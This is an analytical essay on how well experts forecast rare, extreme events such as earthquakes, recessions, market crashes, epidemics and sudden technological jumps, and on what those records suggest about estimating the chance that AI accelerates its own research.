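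The 5% was still a reasonable forecast, because about 19 of every 20 such warnings are false alarms. A chance of a few percent would rarely justify evacuating a coast, but it could justify testing sirens and checking escape routes. The earthquake also broke much the same part of the trench as a magnitude-9 earthquake in 1952, so the 1952 earthquake had not ruled out another great one there within a lifetime.

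### How seismologists test their models

To test a model, seismologists first record how many earthquakes it predicts for each area, period and range of magnitudes. They later compare these predictions with the numbers that occur. If a model predicts 10 earthquakes and 20 occur, the chance of at least that many would be only about 0.3% if the model were right (assuming earthquakes occur independently), so the model is probably wrong. Seismologists can also rank rival models by their logarithmic scores.

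Kagan and Jackson point out that such a test needs only a catalogue of earthquakes. Hazard maps are harder to test because measurements of shaking are scarcer. A map can also be wrong about either which earthquakes will happen or how their shaking will spread.

In the 1990s, Kagan and Jackson tested the idea that large earthquakes are most likely on sections of a fault that have been quiet for a long time. According to Stein and colleagues, forecasts based on this idea located future earthquakes no better than random guessing.

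*Comparing the Performance of Japan's Earthquake Hazard Maps* (Brooks, Stein and Spencer, 2016) uses 510 years of shaking data to compare the official maps with uniform maps, which show the same hazard everywhere, and with randomly shuffled ones. The official maps did worse at predicting the share of places where shaking would exceed the mapped level, but better at matching the strongest shaking in each place. In Italy, tests against about 50 years of measurements could hardly distinguish three rival maps, according to *Atti del 42° Convegno Nazionale* (2024), the proceedings of a geophysics conference.

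Half a century of data from a whole country may therefore be too little to choose between maps, even for ordinary earthquakes. For the largest ones, seismologists have to combine data from the whole world, as Kagan and Jackson did when they compared a count of five magnitude-9 earthquakes with a predicted count of 5.2.

### What carries over to AI

A model of AI progress can also rule out an outcome that the forecaster may never have considered. Suppose someone assumes that effective compute grows at a constant average rate, with small variations from year to year. If they use this model to answer METR's question about a threefold speed-up, they will get a probability of almost zero, because nothing in the model allows AI to speed up AI research. Forecasters can easily find such omissions by asking which outcomes their model can't produce, and can then reserve some probability for the model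 being wrong.

It is much harder to decide how much probability to reserve for a jump in AI. A seismologist who removes a cap on magnitude can replace zero with 3% or 8%, because a law relates the number of large earthquakes to the number of small ones, and the speed of the plates provides a separate check. Historical records and sand layers add centuries of evidence. Forecasters of AI have about 14 years of data on deep learning and no known law that relates small jumps to large ones. The plates will also move at nearly the same speed in the next 30 years as in the last 30, while AI may change the speed of AI research. The earthquake record is a good reason to distrust a zero that nobody chose deliberately, but we can't use it to work out the probability of a jump in AI.

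## Forecasts of recessions and market crashes

Economists almost never predict a recession a year ahead, even though recessions are common enough to have given them many chances to learn. Economics also provides the best evidence of the opposite error, overestimating the chance of unlikely events, because people who bet on such events or insure against crashes often pay too much.

### How late economists recognise recessions

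*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared forecasts for 63 countries with what happened from 1992 to 2014. It used the average forecast of private economists in each country and counted any year in which output fell as a recession. By that definition, 153 of 1,306 country-years (12%) were recessions.

| When economists made the forecast | Recessions they forecast, out of 153 | False alarms in the 1,153 other years |
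|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 |
| April of the year itself | 84 | 27 |
| October of the year itself | 118 | 33 |

With less than three months of the year left, economists still expected growth in 35 of the 153 recessions. The International Monetary Fund's forecasts were almost identical. Economists also underestimated booms, and their growth forecasts were still about 1.5 percentage points too low in December of a boom year. An and colleagues therefore think the errors come mainly from a lack of information, which includes relying on models that can't produce large swings, and less from a fear of looking foolish.

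A single growth forecast is usually near the middle of what the forecaster thinks likely, so the table doesn't show that economists gave recessions a near-zero chance. If every year has a 12% chance of recession and nothing distinguishes the bad years in advance, the best central forecast is growth every year, and it will miss every recession. To find out what chance economists gave recessions, we need surveys in which they stated probabilities.

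### Probabilities in 2008 and 2020

The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, part of the US central bank, surveys professional forecasters every quarter. They estimate the chance that GDP will fall in each of the next few quarters and assign probabilities to ranges of yearly growth and unemployment.

In early 2008 the forecasters put the chance of a fall in GDP that quarter at 47%, but they expected growth of 2.8% in 2009, according to The Bond Buyer's *Philly Fed Forecasters See Much Weaker Growth*. In the next survey they put the chance of a fall at 28.7% for the third quarter and 29.9% for the fourth, The Bond Buyer reported. GDP fell in both quarters, and by about 3% in 2009. The forecasters had taken the possibility of a recession seriously but had not expected one so deep.

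The gap was much wider in 2020. The Philadelphia Fed's *Stronger Output Growth and Higher Job Gains in 2020* (2020) gives the average probabilities from answers received by February 11.

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| GDP falls in the second quarter | 14.9% |
| GDP is lower in 2020 than in 2019 | 3.1% |
| GDP falls by 2.1% to 3.0% in 2020 | 0.03% |
| GDP falls by more than 3% in 2020 | 0.00% |
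| Unemployment averages 6.5% or more in 2020 | 0.00% |

Official statisticians first estimated that GDP had fallen by 3.5% in 2020, and later revised this to about 2.2%. Unemployment averaged 8.1%. The survey had 37 participants, and if one of them had given a 0.2% chance to the range from 8.0% to 8.9%, the average would have rounded to 0.01%, so practically everyone must have given it zero. Yet unemployment had been that high as recently as 2012. By the next survey, the chance of a fall in GDP in the second quarter had risen to 98.1%, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020).

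In February 2020, forecasters were sensible to give a bad quarter a 14.9% chance, but they should have given a very bad year more than zero. METR's superforecasters similarly gave a low chance to a speed-up in AI progress but a near-zero chance to its most extreme consequences.

### How often economists give zero to what happens

The European Central Bank has run a similar survey since 1999. Kenny, Kostka and Masera (2011), in *How Informative are the Subjective Density Forecasts of Macroeconomists?*, counted how often forecasters gave exactly zero probability to the range that turned out to contain the result. The median forecaster did this in 47% of survey rounds for growth one year ahead and in 53% for growth two years ahead. The figures for inflation were 20% and 24%.

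Most of these zeros were less serious than the American ones of 2020, because each range was only about half a percentage point wide. In January 2008, for example, one forecaster used three ranges for third-quarter growth and gave a 70% chance to growth of 1.5% to 1.9%. Growth was between 0.0% and 0.4%, a range that forecaster had given zero. Another forecaster used eight ranges and gave about 10% to the one that turned out to be right. People who leave a range blank may not think it impossible, and a smooth curve fitted to their answers would put a little probability there.

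The survey form was also part of the problem. Until early 2009 its lowest range covered every fall in GDP of more than 1.5%, so forecasters could not give separate probabilities to a moderate recession and to the collapse then under way. The bank then added ten ranges and moved the lowest threshold to −6%. Kenny and colleagues calculated that even a forecast spread equally across every range on the form would have given the actual growth rate zero probability in 11% of rounds.

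The forecasters were still responsible for many of the zeros. One year ahead, the typical forecaster's distribution for growth had a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points, but the typical error was 1.2 points, an average raised considerably by the errors of 2008 and 2009. Two years ahead, the evenly spread forecast scored better than every expert in the panel.

American forecasters are also overconfident when they predict one to two years ahead. *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), from the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, compared forecasters' squared errors with the variance they had expected. At that range, the squared errors were two to four times the expected variance, so the true spread was about 1.4 to 2 times as wide as forecasters thought. This result is statistically clear for growth but not for inflation. When predicting less than a year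 ahead, forecasters were slightly underconfident.

Company executives do worse. Over ten years, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 stock market forecasts from executives for *Managerial Miscalibration*. The executives' 80% intervals contained the actual return only 36% of the time.

### Losses of 25 standard deviations

Banks used risk models with the same weakness. In August 2007 a Goldman Sachs hedge fund had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. David Viniar, the bank's chief financial officer, said it was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

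Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, worked out how often losses of various sizes should occur if daily results follow a bell curve. We can repeat the calculation with a heavy-tailed curve, Student's *t*-distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to have the same standard deviation. The chance of a loss of more than *k* standard deviations is then

½ − (1/π) × (arctan *k* + *k*/(1 + *k*²))

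For large losses, this chance shrinks with the cube of *k*, far more slowly than under a bell curve. The table assumes 250 trading days a year.

| Loss on one day, in standard deviations | Bell curve | Heavy-tailed curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Once in 44 days | Once in 49 days |
| 5 | Once in 14,000 years | Once in 2.5 years |
| 10 | Once in 5 × 10²⁰ years | Once in 19 years |
| 25 | Once in 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years | Once in 300 years |

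The two curves give losses of two standard deviations almost the same probability, so a risk manager who checked only ordinary bad days could not have told them apart. *Evaluating the RiskMetrics Methodology in Measuring Volatility and Value-at-Risk in Financial Markets* tested a popular bell-curve model on 30 large American stocks from 1996 to 2000. The model accurately estimated the loss to expect on the worst 5% of days but underestimated rarer losses.

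Dowd and colleagues knew that real losses have heavy tails, but they dismissed this in a footnote, arguing that a probability even 10¹⁰⁰ times higher would still be negligible. The heavy-tailed curve makes a 25-standard-deviation loss more than 10¹³² times more likely, enough that a long-lived bank might see one. The figure depends on how heavy the tail is. With four degrees of freedom instead of three, the wait for such a loss is about 2,100 years.

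Neither curve explains several such days in a row if the days are independent. But turbulent days come in clusters, and a standard deviation measured in calm years is too small once a cluster begins. If the true standard deviation had risen to five times the model's figure, a loss of 25 standard deviations by the model's figure was a loss of five by the true one.

A warning had also come 20 years earlier, when the Dow Jones share index fell 22.6% on October 19, 1987. According to the forum post *When the uncertainty about the model is higher than the uncertainty in the model*, this was apparently a 20-standard-deviation event under the models of the time. Partners in Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that failed in 1998, blamed a "10 sigma" (10-standard-deviation) event. Taleb replies in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) that such a loss is evidence against the model.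 By the table's figures, a loss of 10 standard deviations is almost 3 × 10¹⁹ times more likely under the heavy-tailed curve than under the bell curve, so even someone who had put the odds at a million to one in favor of the bell curve should abandon it after such a loss.

### Overpriced long shots

Gamblers often make the opposite mistake and overestimate the chance of unlikely events. A prediction market contract typically pays $1 if an event happens, so people who buy overpriced long shots lose money on average.

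Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers or Takers*, studied 46,282 contracts on Kalshi, an American prediction market, and found that people who paid less than 10 cents for a contract lost over 60% of their money. At that rate, events priced at 5% happen only about 2% of the time. There are signs that this overpricing is shrinking, and prices were otherwise fairly accurate.

The evidence from Polymarket, a larger market, is less clear. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analysed 588 million trades and found that the result depends on the averaging method.

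| What counts equally | Average return on contracts under 10 cents | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every dollar spent | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% |
| Every contract | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% |
| Every event, with its related contracts grouped | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% |

Long shots in politics lost 46% of the money spent on them, while those in sports made a profit, though not a statistically clear one. The 19.3% loss corresponds to an average price of about 1.2 cents for contracts that paid out about 1.0% of the time, so a forecaster who copied those prices would have been off by only about a fifth of a percentage point.

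### Why long shots cost too much

Fees explain little of this. People who accepted an offer on Kalshi paid a fee of 0.07 × *P* × (1 − *P*) dollars per contract, where *P* is the price in dollars. On a 5-cent contract, this is a third of a cent, or about 7% of the price, far less than the 60% loss. People who posted offers paid no fee, but their returns showed the same bias. Long shots also lost money in Polymarket markets that had no fees.

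Two studies give evidence against another possible explanation, that correcting a price ties up too much money. To bet against a 5-cent contract, a trader has to put up 95 cents and wait until it settles. Bürgi and colleagues looked only at the last ten days before closing, when the lost interest is about 0.1%. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe compared events where traders need less cash to sell long shots with events where they need more. If tied-up cash were the cause, buyers should have lost less where sellers needed less cash, but they lost more (26% of the money they spent, against 10%), though the events may have differed in other ways.

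Losing interest on tied-up money matters much more for contracts that run for years, as many AI contracts do. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening within four years, safe savings earn 4% a year, and the platform pays no interest. A contract that pays $1 if the event *doesn't* happen is then worth 0.99/1.04⁴, or about 85 cents. Traders therefore do no better than savings by betting against the event unless the contract that pays if it happens trades above about 15 cents. Lost interest alone could account for about four cents of the 5-cent price for a resolution of P versus NP before 2028.

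People may also like long shots, as they like lottery tickets. Some Polymarket accounts keep buying them. The 10% of accounts with the strongest past preference for long shots made 27% of the next month's long-shot purchases by value. But they lost 22%, hardly more than the 20% that everyone else lost, so a small group of enthusiasts can't explain the pattern. Bürgi and colleagues can reproduce Kalshi's prices by assuming that traders disagree modestly and slightly overstate small probabilities. We can't tell from prices alone whether a buyer misjudges the odds or knows them and enjoys the gamble.

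### Insurance against disasters

Investors can insure against a crash by buying put options, which pay out if share prices fall below a set level. Options against large falls in American shares have usually cost much more than they paid out, especially since 1987. Their price may still be reasonable, even though they resemble other overpriced long shots.

In 1988 the economist Thomas Rietz proposed that American shares had earned so much more than safe bonds because investors wanted compensation for the risk of a collapse worse than any in the data. In 2006 Robert Barro looked for such disasters in other countries and counted 60 falls in output per person of 15% or more across 35 countries in the twentieth century, a rate of about 1.7% per country per year.

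At that rate, a 50-year record has a 42% chance of containing no disaster (0.983⁵⁰). Crash insurance would look overpriced in such a record even if its price were exactly right. People also need money more in a disaster. If a dollar is worth three times as much to them during a disaster, they will pay about 5 cents for a contract that pays $1 in a disaster with a 1.7% chance. Treating that price as a probability would overestimate the risk threefold, even though the buyers paid a reasonable price.

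This theory is hard to refute, because a bad enough unseen disaster can justify almost any price. Barro's rate depends heavily on the world wars and the Great Depression, which may be a poor guide to the present. The theory also can't explain the losses on Kalshi, where tens of thousands of contracts have already paid out or expired.

### When people err low and when they err high

Economists underestimate the chance of extreme outcomes mainly when they forecast the size of a change a year or more ahead, and most of all when their model or the survey form has no room for extremes. Over shorter periods, they allow for slightly too much uncertainty. Traders overestimate the chance of a specific unlikely event when a market offers a large payout on it and betting against it earns little.

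The superforecasters in METR's survey were more like the economists, because they were estimating the size of changes several years away and weren't buying a chance of a large payout. Their near-zero figures for extreme consequences are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, although, unlike the economists of February 2020, they were considering events that may never have happened before. A low price on a long-running prediction market may instead be too high, since the interest traders lose on money tied up in bets and the appeal of long shots can both push it above the true chance.

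## Forecasts of epidemics

Epidemics resemble self-reinforcing AI progress more closely than earthquakes or recessions do, because each infection causes more infections. Forecasters have made large errors in both directions. In early 2020 most experts expected far too few deaths from COVID-19, while the best-known projection of the 2014 Ebola epidemic was many times too high.

### What experts and the public expected in 2020

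In April 2020, Recchia and colleagues asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public to predict four figures for the end of the year. Most of the experts were statisticians, mathematical modellers or clinicians, and 19 were epidemiologists. For each figure, people gave a best estimate and then a 75% interval.

| Question | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts' intervals that contained it | Public's intervals that contained it |
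|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.6 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

Both groups underestimated deaths and infections, which grow by compounding. But the public greatly overestimated how deadly each infection was, so general optimism can't explain why its forecast of infections was 25 times too low. Recchia and colleagues also describe a German survey from mid-March. Deaths passed its median forecast for the whole of 2020 within 16 days.

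The experts probably answered quickly, and people tend to give narrower intervals when they give a best estimate first. The outcomes for infections and fatality rates are also estimates. Even so, the experts' intervals were much too narrow on every question, as in other studies of overprecision.

### A panel of disease modellers

American specialists did better when researchers combined their forecasts. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) reports 13 weekly surveys of infectious disease modellers from February to May 2020. A total of 41 experts took part, about 19 in a typical week. McAndrew and Reich averaged the experts' probability distributions with equal weights.

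The median of the combined forecast for cases at the end of the week was on average 51% too low in the first four surveys and 2.5% too high in the other nine. In each of the first five surveys, the typical expert's forecast of cases scored below a benchmark that spread its probability evenly between the lowest and highest figures any expert gave. The combined forecast beat at least half of the individual experts on 36 of the 44 questions that McAndrew and Reich could score this way.

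The combined forecast also gave high death tolls a substantial probability early on. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, it put the chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year at 66%, and of more than 250,000 at about 45%. The count reached 336,802. A model that the federal government used in late March had predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August.

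All 13 of the combined 90% intervals for weekly cases contained the outcome. McAndrew and Reich suggest that the intervals may have been too wide, but 13 accurate and independent 90% intervals would all contain the outcome 25% of the time. Narrower intervals missed the outcome when cases were growing fastest. Recchia and colleagues note that in the survey of March 16–17, the combined 80% interval for the following Sunday ended at 24,180 cases, but the country had 33,404. For the Sunday after that, the interval ended at 81,500, but the country had 139,061, which was above the highest estimates given by 15 of the 18 experts.

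Cases may be harder to model than deaths. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* describes two later comparisons in which groups of people predicted COVID-19 cases better than models did, while combined models predicted deaths better. Most deaths in the next few weeks follow from infections that have already happened, whereas new cases depend more on how people will behave.

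### How a small error in the growth rate becomes a large one

The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of people that each infected person infects. If *R* stays constant, an outbreak that starts with *C* cases has

*C* × *R*ⁿ

new cases in its *n*th generation of infections. Starting from 100 cases, the tenth generation has about 1,380 cases if *R* is 1.3 and 102,400 if *R* is 2. The second value of *R* is 54% higher than the first, but it produces 74 times as many cases.

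In each outbreak, every generation of cases is a constant multiple of the one before, so neither outbreak jumps. But when *R* is 2, the tenth generation has more cases than all the earlier ones together, so anyone who expected the same number of new cases each generation will think cases have suddenly jumped.

Suppose a forecaster's beliefs about *R* follow a bell curve centred on 1.65, with an 80% chance that *R* lies between 1.3 and 2. The median forecast for the tenth generation is then about 15,000 cases, and the 80% interval runs from 1,380 to 102,400. If the forecaster instead gives an interval that extends equally far on each side of 15,000, it can't go above 30,000, because the number of cases can't be below zero. But the forecaster's beliefs about *R* imply a 33% chance of more than 30,000 cases. The average number of cases is also nearly three times the median. A forecaster can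 avoid this mistake by choosing the interval for *R* first and then calculating the number of cases at each end.

This calculation assumes that an error in *R* persists. If *R* instead varied independently from one generation to the next, high values would partly cancel low ones. Some epidemic models include only this kind of random variation. According to NC State University, two of its researchers, Farazmand and Mamis, found that such a model under-predicted the spread of the Omicron variant of COVID-19. Adding more random variation made the model predict a less severe epidemic.

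Compounding can also turn a light-tailed growth rate into a heavy-tailed number of deaths, as Taleb points out in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*. Suppose cases multiply by e^*g* in each generation, where *g* is fixed for each epidemic but varies between epidemics. If *g* follows an exponential distribution with mean *m*, the chance that cases grow by more than a factor of *x* in *n* generations is

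P(*g* > ln *x* / *n*) = *x*^(−1/(*mn*))

If *m* is 0.2 and *n* is 10, the chance of a 100-fold increase is 10%, and the chance of a 10,000-fold increase is still 1%. The tail gets heavier the longer the growth lasts. Real epidemics eventually run out of people to infect, so the formula can't hold for extremely large *x*.

### How often severe pandemics happen

The historical record gives some idea of how often epidemics become this large. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) assembled data on 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They measured an epidemic's intensity as deaths per year divided by world population, and found that the distribution of intensities has a heavy tail. They combined this distribution with the number of outbreaks from 2000 to 2019 to estimate how often severe pandemics should now occur. A correction published in 2023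 cut the estimated frequency by more than half.

| Intensity of the pandemic | Average interval, first version | Average interval, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 59 years | 129 years |
| COVID-19 without any countermeasures | 209 years | 523 years |
| 1918 influenza | 400 years | About 880 years |

News reports had already spread the older figures. The World Economic Forum (2021), for example, put the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 at about 2% in any year, while the corrected estimate is about 0.8%. A near-zero forecast of 0.8% for next year may well be right, even though the same rate gives a 54% chance of such a pandemic over a century.

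Other methods give higher figures. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (2023), Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues used simulations to estimate a 2–3% yearly chance of an event with COVID-19's death toll. Marani and colleagues also warn that new diseases may emerge more often as people change the environment. If the rate of emergence tripled, the yearly chance of an extreme epidemic would roughly triple too.

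Estimates for still larger pandemics depend heavily on the shape of the tail. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least 1,000 people. They estimated a tail so heavy that the average death toll would be infinite if the world's population did not limit it. With that limit, they put the average at 7 million deaths, compared with 4.9 million in the raw data. Their result hardly changed when they altered each death toll by up to 20% or left out a few epidemics at random.

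Álvaro Corral, a physicist, objects that leaving out known epidemics can't correct for unknown ones. The list has only one epidemic that began between 736 and 1484, the Black Death, so historians have probably missed many. In *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020), Corral also fitted a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. This distribution matched the data just as well and has a finite average. Corral's *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) adds that only the 21 largest epidemics are consistent with Cirillo and Taleb's kind of tail.

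An epidemic that kills at least 1,000 people has a 3.8% chance of killing more than 100 million and a 1.7% chance of killing more than a billion under one of Corral's two fitted curves. Under the other, the chances are 1.6% and 0.25%. Corral's criticism therefore weakens the claim that the average death toll is infinite, but it leaves a substantial chance of enormous epidemics. It also shows that 2,500 years of incomplete records are weak evidence about epidemics larger than any they include.

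### Forecasts that were too high

In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected up to 1.4 million Ebola cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by January 20, 2015. The whole West African epidemic ended with about 28,600 reported cases. The 1.4 million included an allowance for unreported cases. Without it, the projection was 550,000, still about 19 times the final count. The CDC had assumed that neither official measures nor people's behaviour would change. It also published a scenario in which about 70% of patients received care that kept them from infecting others, and the epidemic nearly ended by January.

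Other Ebola forecasts were also too high. Recchia and colleagues cite a review in which only 37% of forecasts came within 50% of the actual number of deaths. Four of seven forecasts that the review classed as best cases still predicted more deaths than occurred.

Early figures for the 2009 influenza pandemic exaggerated its severity. In July 2009, British planners' worst case was 65,000 deaths in the UK, and officials eventually counted 457. In Cirillo and Taleb's data, the worldwide toll was 152,000 to 575,000, below the 1 million or more in each of the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968. Doctors notice severe cases of a new disease first and miss many mild ones, so early estimates of its fatality rate tend to be too high. The experts of April 2020 likewise overestimated COVID-19's worldwide fatality rate by a factor of two.

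In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), John Ioannidis, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner gave examples of hospital demand forecasts that far exceeded the number of patients who came. According to *The system-wide effects of dispatch, response and operational performance on emergency medical services during Covid-19*, they blamed poor data, wrong assumptions, group-think and selective reporting, among other causes. Most of these causes could produce errors in either direction, and the year-end death forecasts from the British experts, the American panel and the federal government's model were all too low. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two-thirds of the case models the CDC collected did no better than assuming case numbers would stay the same, and that errors grew as the pandemic went on.

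Some published figures were meant as worst cases rather than best estimates. In March 2020, Petropoulos and Makridakis noted in *Forecasting the novel coronavirus COVID-19* that the risks of forecasting too low and too high were far from equal. Planners who fear an underestimate have good reason to prepare for a worst case, but anyone who scores that worst case as a forecast will conclude that forecasters exaggerate.

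### Whether warnings changed the outcome

A dire forecast can also lead people to take precautions that prevent it from coming true. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* makes this point in defence of modellers whose highest projected death tolls assumed no countermeasures. Marani and colleagues cite an estimate that in some countries up to eight times as many people would have died of COVID-19 without lockdowns and similar measures. A projection of eight times the actual death toll could therefore have been accurate about what would happen without them. People and governments were also reacting to full hospitals, so the projections were not the only reason they acted.

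The argument is weaker for the other two cases. Warnings can't have made the 2009 virus milder. In Liberia, new Ebola cases were falling before most of the treatment centres that US troops built had opened. Local people probably caused much of the decline by changing how they cared for the sick and buried the dead, and they could see the epidemic around them without the CDC's projection.

Forecasters can reduce this problem by giving separate forecasts for different responses. In May 2020, McAndrew and Reich asked their panel to forecast daily cases in Texas in mid-June. The combined forecast was 1,358 if the state continued to loosen restrictions and 825 if it did not. Texas reopened its shops, so only the first forecast could be scored, and it was 23% too low.

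### Compounding in AI research

If AI speeds up AI research, the outcome may also depend on one uncertain rate, the percentage by which each round of improvement speeds up the next. Research must speed up by 11.6% per round to become three times as fast over ten rounds. Suppose three forecasters all expect 5% per round, and their beliefs follow bell curves with standard deviations of 2.5, 5 and 10 percentage points. They should put the chance of a tripling at about 0.4%, 9% and 25%, respectively. Forecasters who agree on the most likely rate can therefore disagree about whether the chance of a tripling is near zero or substantial.

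Epidemiologists can usually estimate *R* within weeks and compare it with the values for earlier diseases. AI forecasters have little comparable data. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic covers only one company and has a wide range. Forecasts should therefore be wide too, and include the possibility that the feedback fades. The CDC's Ebola projection was wrong because it assumed nothing would slow the early growth, and a shortage of chips or slow experiments could slow AI research. AI forecasts may also affect their own accuracy, since predicting rapid progress could attract more investment or persuade governments to restrict development.

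## How often technologies have jumped ahead of their trend

AI forecasters have few comparable cases within AI, but they can look at how often other technologies have jumped. AI Impacts studied 38 technological trends and found that 12 contained at least one clear jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. The researchers chose these trends because they suspected jumps, so the share among all technologies is probably much lower.

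### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers collected about 90 suggestions by asking on social media, offering a reward and searching for images of abrupt graphs. For each suggestion they investigated, they looked for historical data on a measure that the technology might have changed, such as how much cotton one worker could clean in a day. They left about 50 suggestions unexamined or unfinished.

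At each data point, they calculated the measure's past rate of improvement, treating progress as linear or exponential unless the data clearly had another shape. They kept using the old rate after a single jump and switched to a faster one only after two jumps in a row. A lasting acceleration therefore appears in their data as one or two jumps, or none if it was gradual.

Finally, a researcher judged whether each jump clearly broke with the earlier trend. If the earlier data were too sparse or noisy to tell, the jump did not count as "robust".

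| Kind of jump | Jumps found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| Over 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| Over 10 years and robust | 20 | 16 |
| Over 100 years and robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events caused the 14 jumps in the last row, because one event can affect several measures. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists them: the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, a German gun that shelled Paris in the First World War, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental ballistic missile and a new superconductor.

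### Three jumps and their causes

Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The highest such temperature rose from 4.2 kelvins in 1911 to 35 in 1986, or 0.41 a year. In 1987 a new material reached 93 kelvins. The size of the jump is

(93 − 35)/0.41 − 1 ≈ 140 years

The material belonged to a new class of ceramics, and the accepted theory had seemed to rule out superconductors above about 30 kelvins. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts the rate of progress after that at 5.7 kelvins a year. At that rate, the same jump would have equaled only about nine years of progress.

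Nuclear weapons were a much larger jump. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful, doubling about every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, an increase of about 11 more doublings, or roughly 5,600 years of progress at that rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more detailed data and puts the jump at about 7,000 years. It happened mainly because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, but the United States also spent far more on the project than anyone had spent on explosives research before.

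Nuclear weapons made no clear jump in cost. An early nuclear weapon cost about $16,800 to make per ton of TNT equivalent, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,500. Nuclear weapons became the cheaper option within a few years. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that by 1950 nuclear bombing cost about a tenth as much as firebombing for the same number of deaths.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner and 351 years ahead of the trend. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but their speed could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Steady progress in range and speed therefore produced a sudden jump in crossing speed. Grace thinks people who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted the similar jump caused by missiles in 1957. AI research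 could have a similar threshold. If AI can do all but one step of a research project, people still have to do that step, and the project may not go much faster until AI can do it too.

### A count from a Wikipedia list

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid AI Impacts' selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and reading briefly about each. Sempere judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the 50 (24%) had a jump that Sempere considered big. Sempere guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' test for large and robust jumps. That would be 8% of the technologies, compared with 32% of AI Impacts' trends.

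Sempere's sample is fairer, but the judgments are rougher, and Sempere acknowledged that someone interested in jumps might see too many. In the comments, a researcher from AI Impacts suggested that broad categories such as robotics are more likely to include a jump because they contain many technologies. Sempere split the list into broad and narrow categories and found big jumps in 24% of each.

Another commenter thought the distinction was nearly useless, because with enough hindsight someone can find a smooth graph behind almost anything. The commenter preferred to ask whether a change came too suddenly for the people who had to respond. Progress in large ships may have been gradual for European shipbuilders, for example, but not for the Aztecs. This is a good objection for anyone deciding how to prepare for AI, although jumps are much harder to count by that standard.

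### From counts to yearly chances

We estimate the yearly rate of jumps by dividing the number of jumps by the number of years observed, both summed over all trends. If we assume that this rate is constant, we can calculate the chance of a jump within ten years. The result depends heavily on which jumps and years we include.

| Jumps and method | Chance per year, for one trend | Chance within ten years |
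|---|---|---|
| Large and robust, all years of all trends pooled (AI Impacts) | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| Large and robust, average of each trend's own rate (AI Impacts) | 0.1% | 1% |
| Large and robust, since 1850 only | 0.14% | 1.4% |
| Over 10 years, robust or not | 0.6% | 6% |
| Large and robust, Sempere's guess for AI | 0.6% | 5.5% |

The rate in the first row is low because a few trends include thousands of early years with poor data. The third row assumes that all 38 trends ran from 1850 to 2020, when nine of the ten events happened. Some trends were shorter, so the true rate in this sample is higher. The fourth row is the rate in the second row multiplied by 88/14, the ratio of all jumps to large robust ones.

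Sempere's figure for AI combines a 30% chance that AI is the kind of technology that jumps with a 2% yearly chance of a jump if it is. Sempere started from about 10% and 1% for technologies in general and raised both for AI based on forecasting experience. The 1% came from an average wait of 88 years for a technology's first big jump, counting from 1750 or the technology's start, whichever was later. Counting from each technology's first mention instead gives an average wait of 1,055 years and a yearly chance of 0.1%.

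The chance of seeing a jump also depends on how many measures are counted. If each of 20 independent measures has a 1% chance of a jump within ten years, the chance that at least one jumps is 18%. AI benchmarks tend to rise together, so the real figure would be lower, but a jump in "some important measure of AI" is still more likely than a jump in one particular benchmark.

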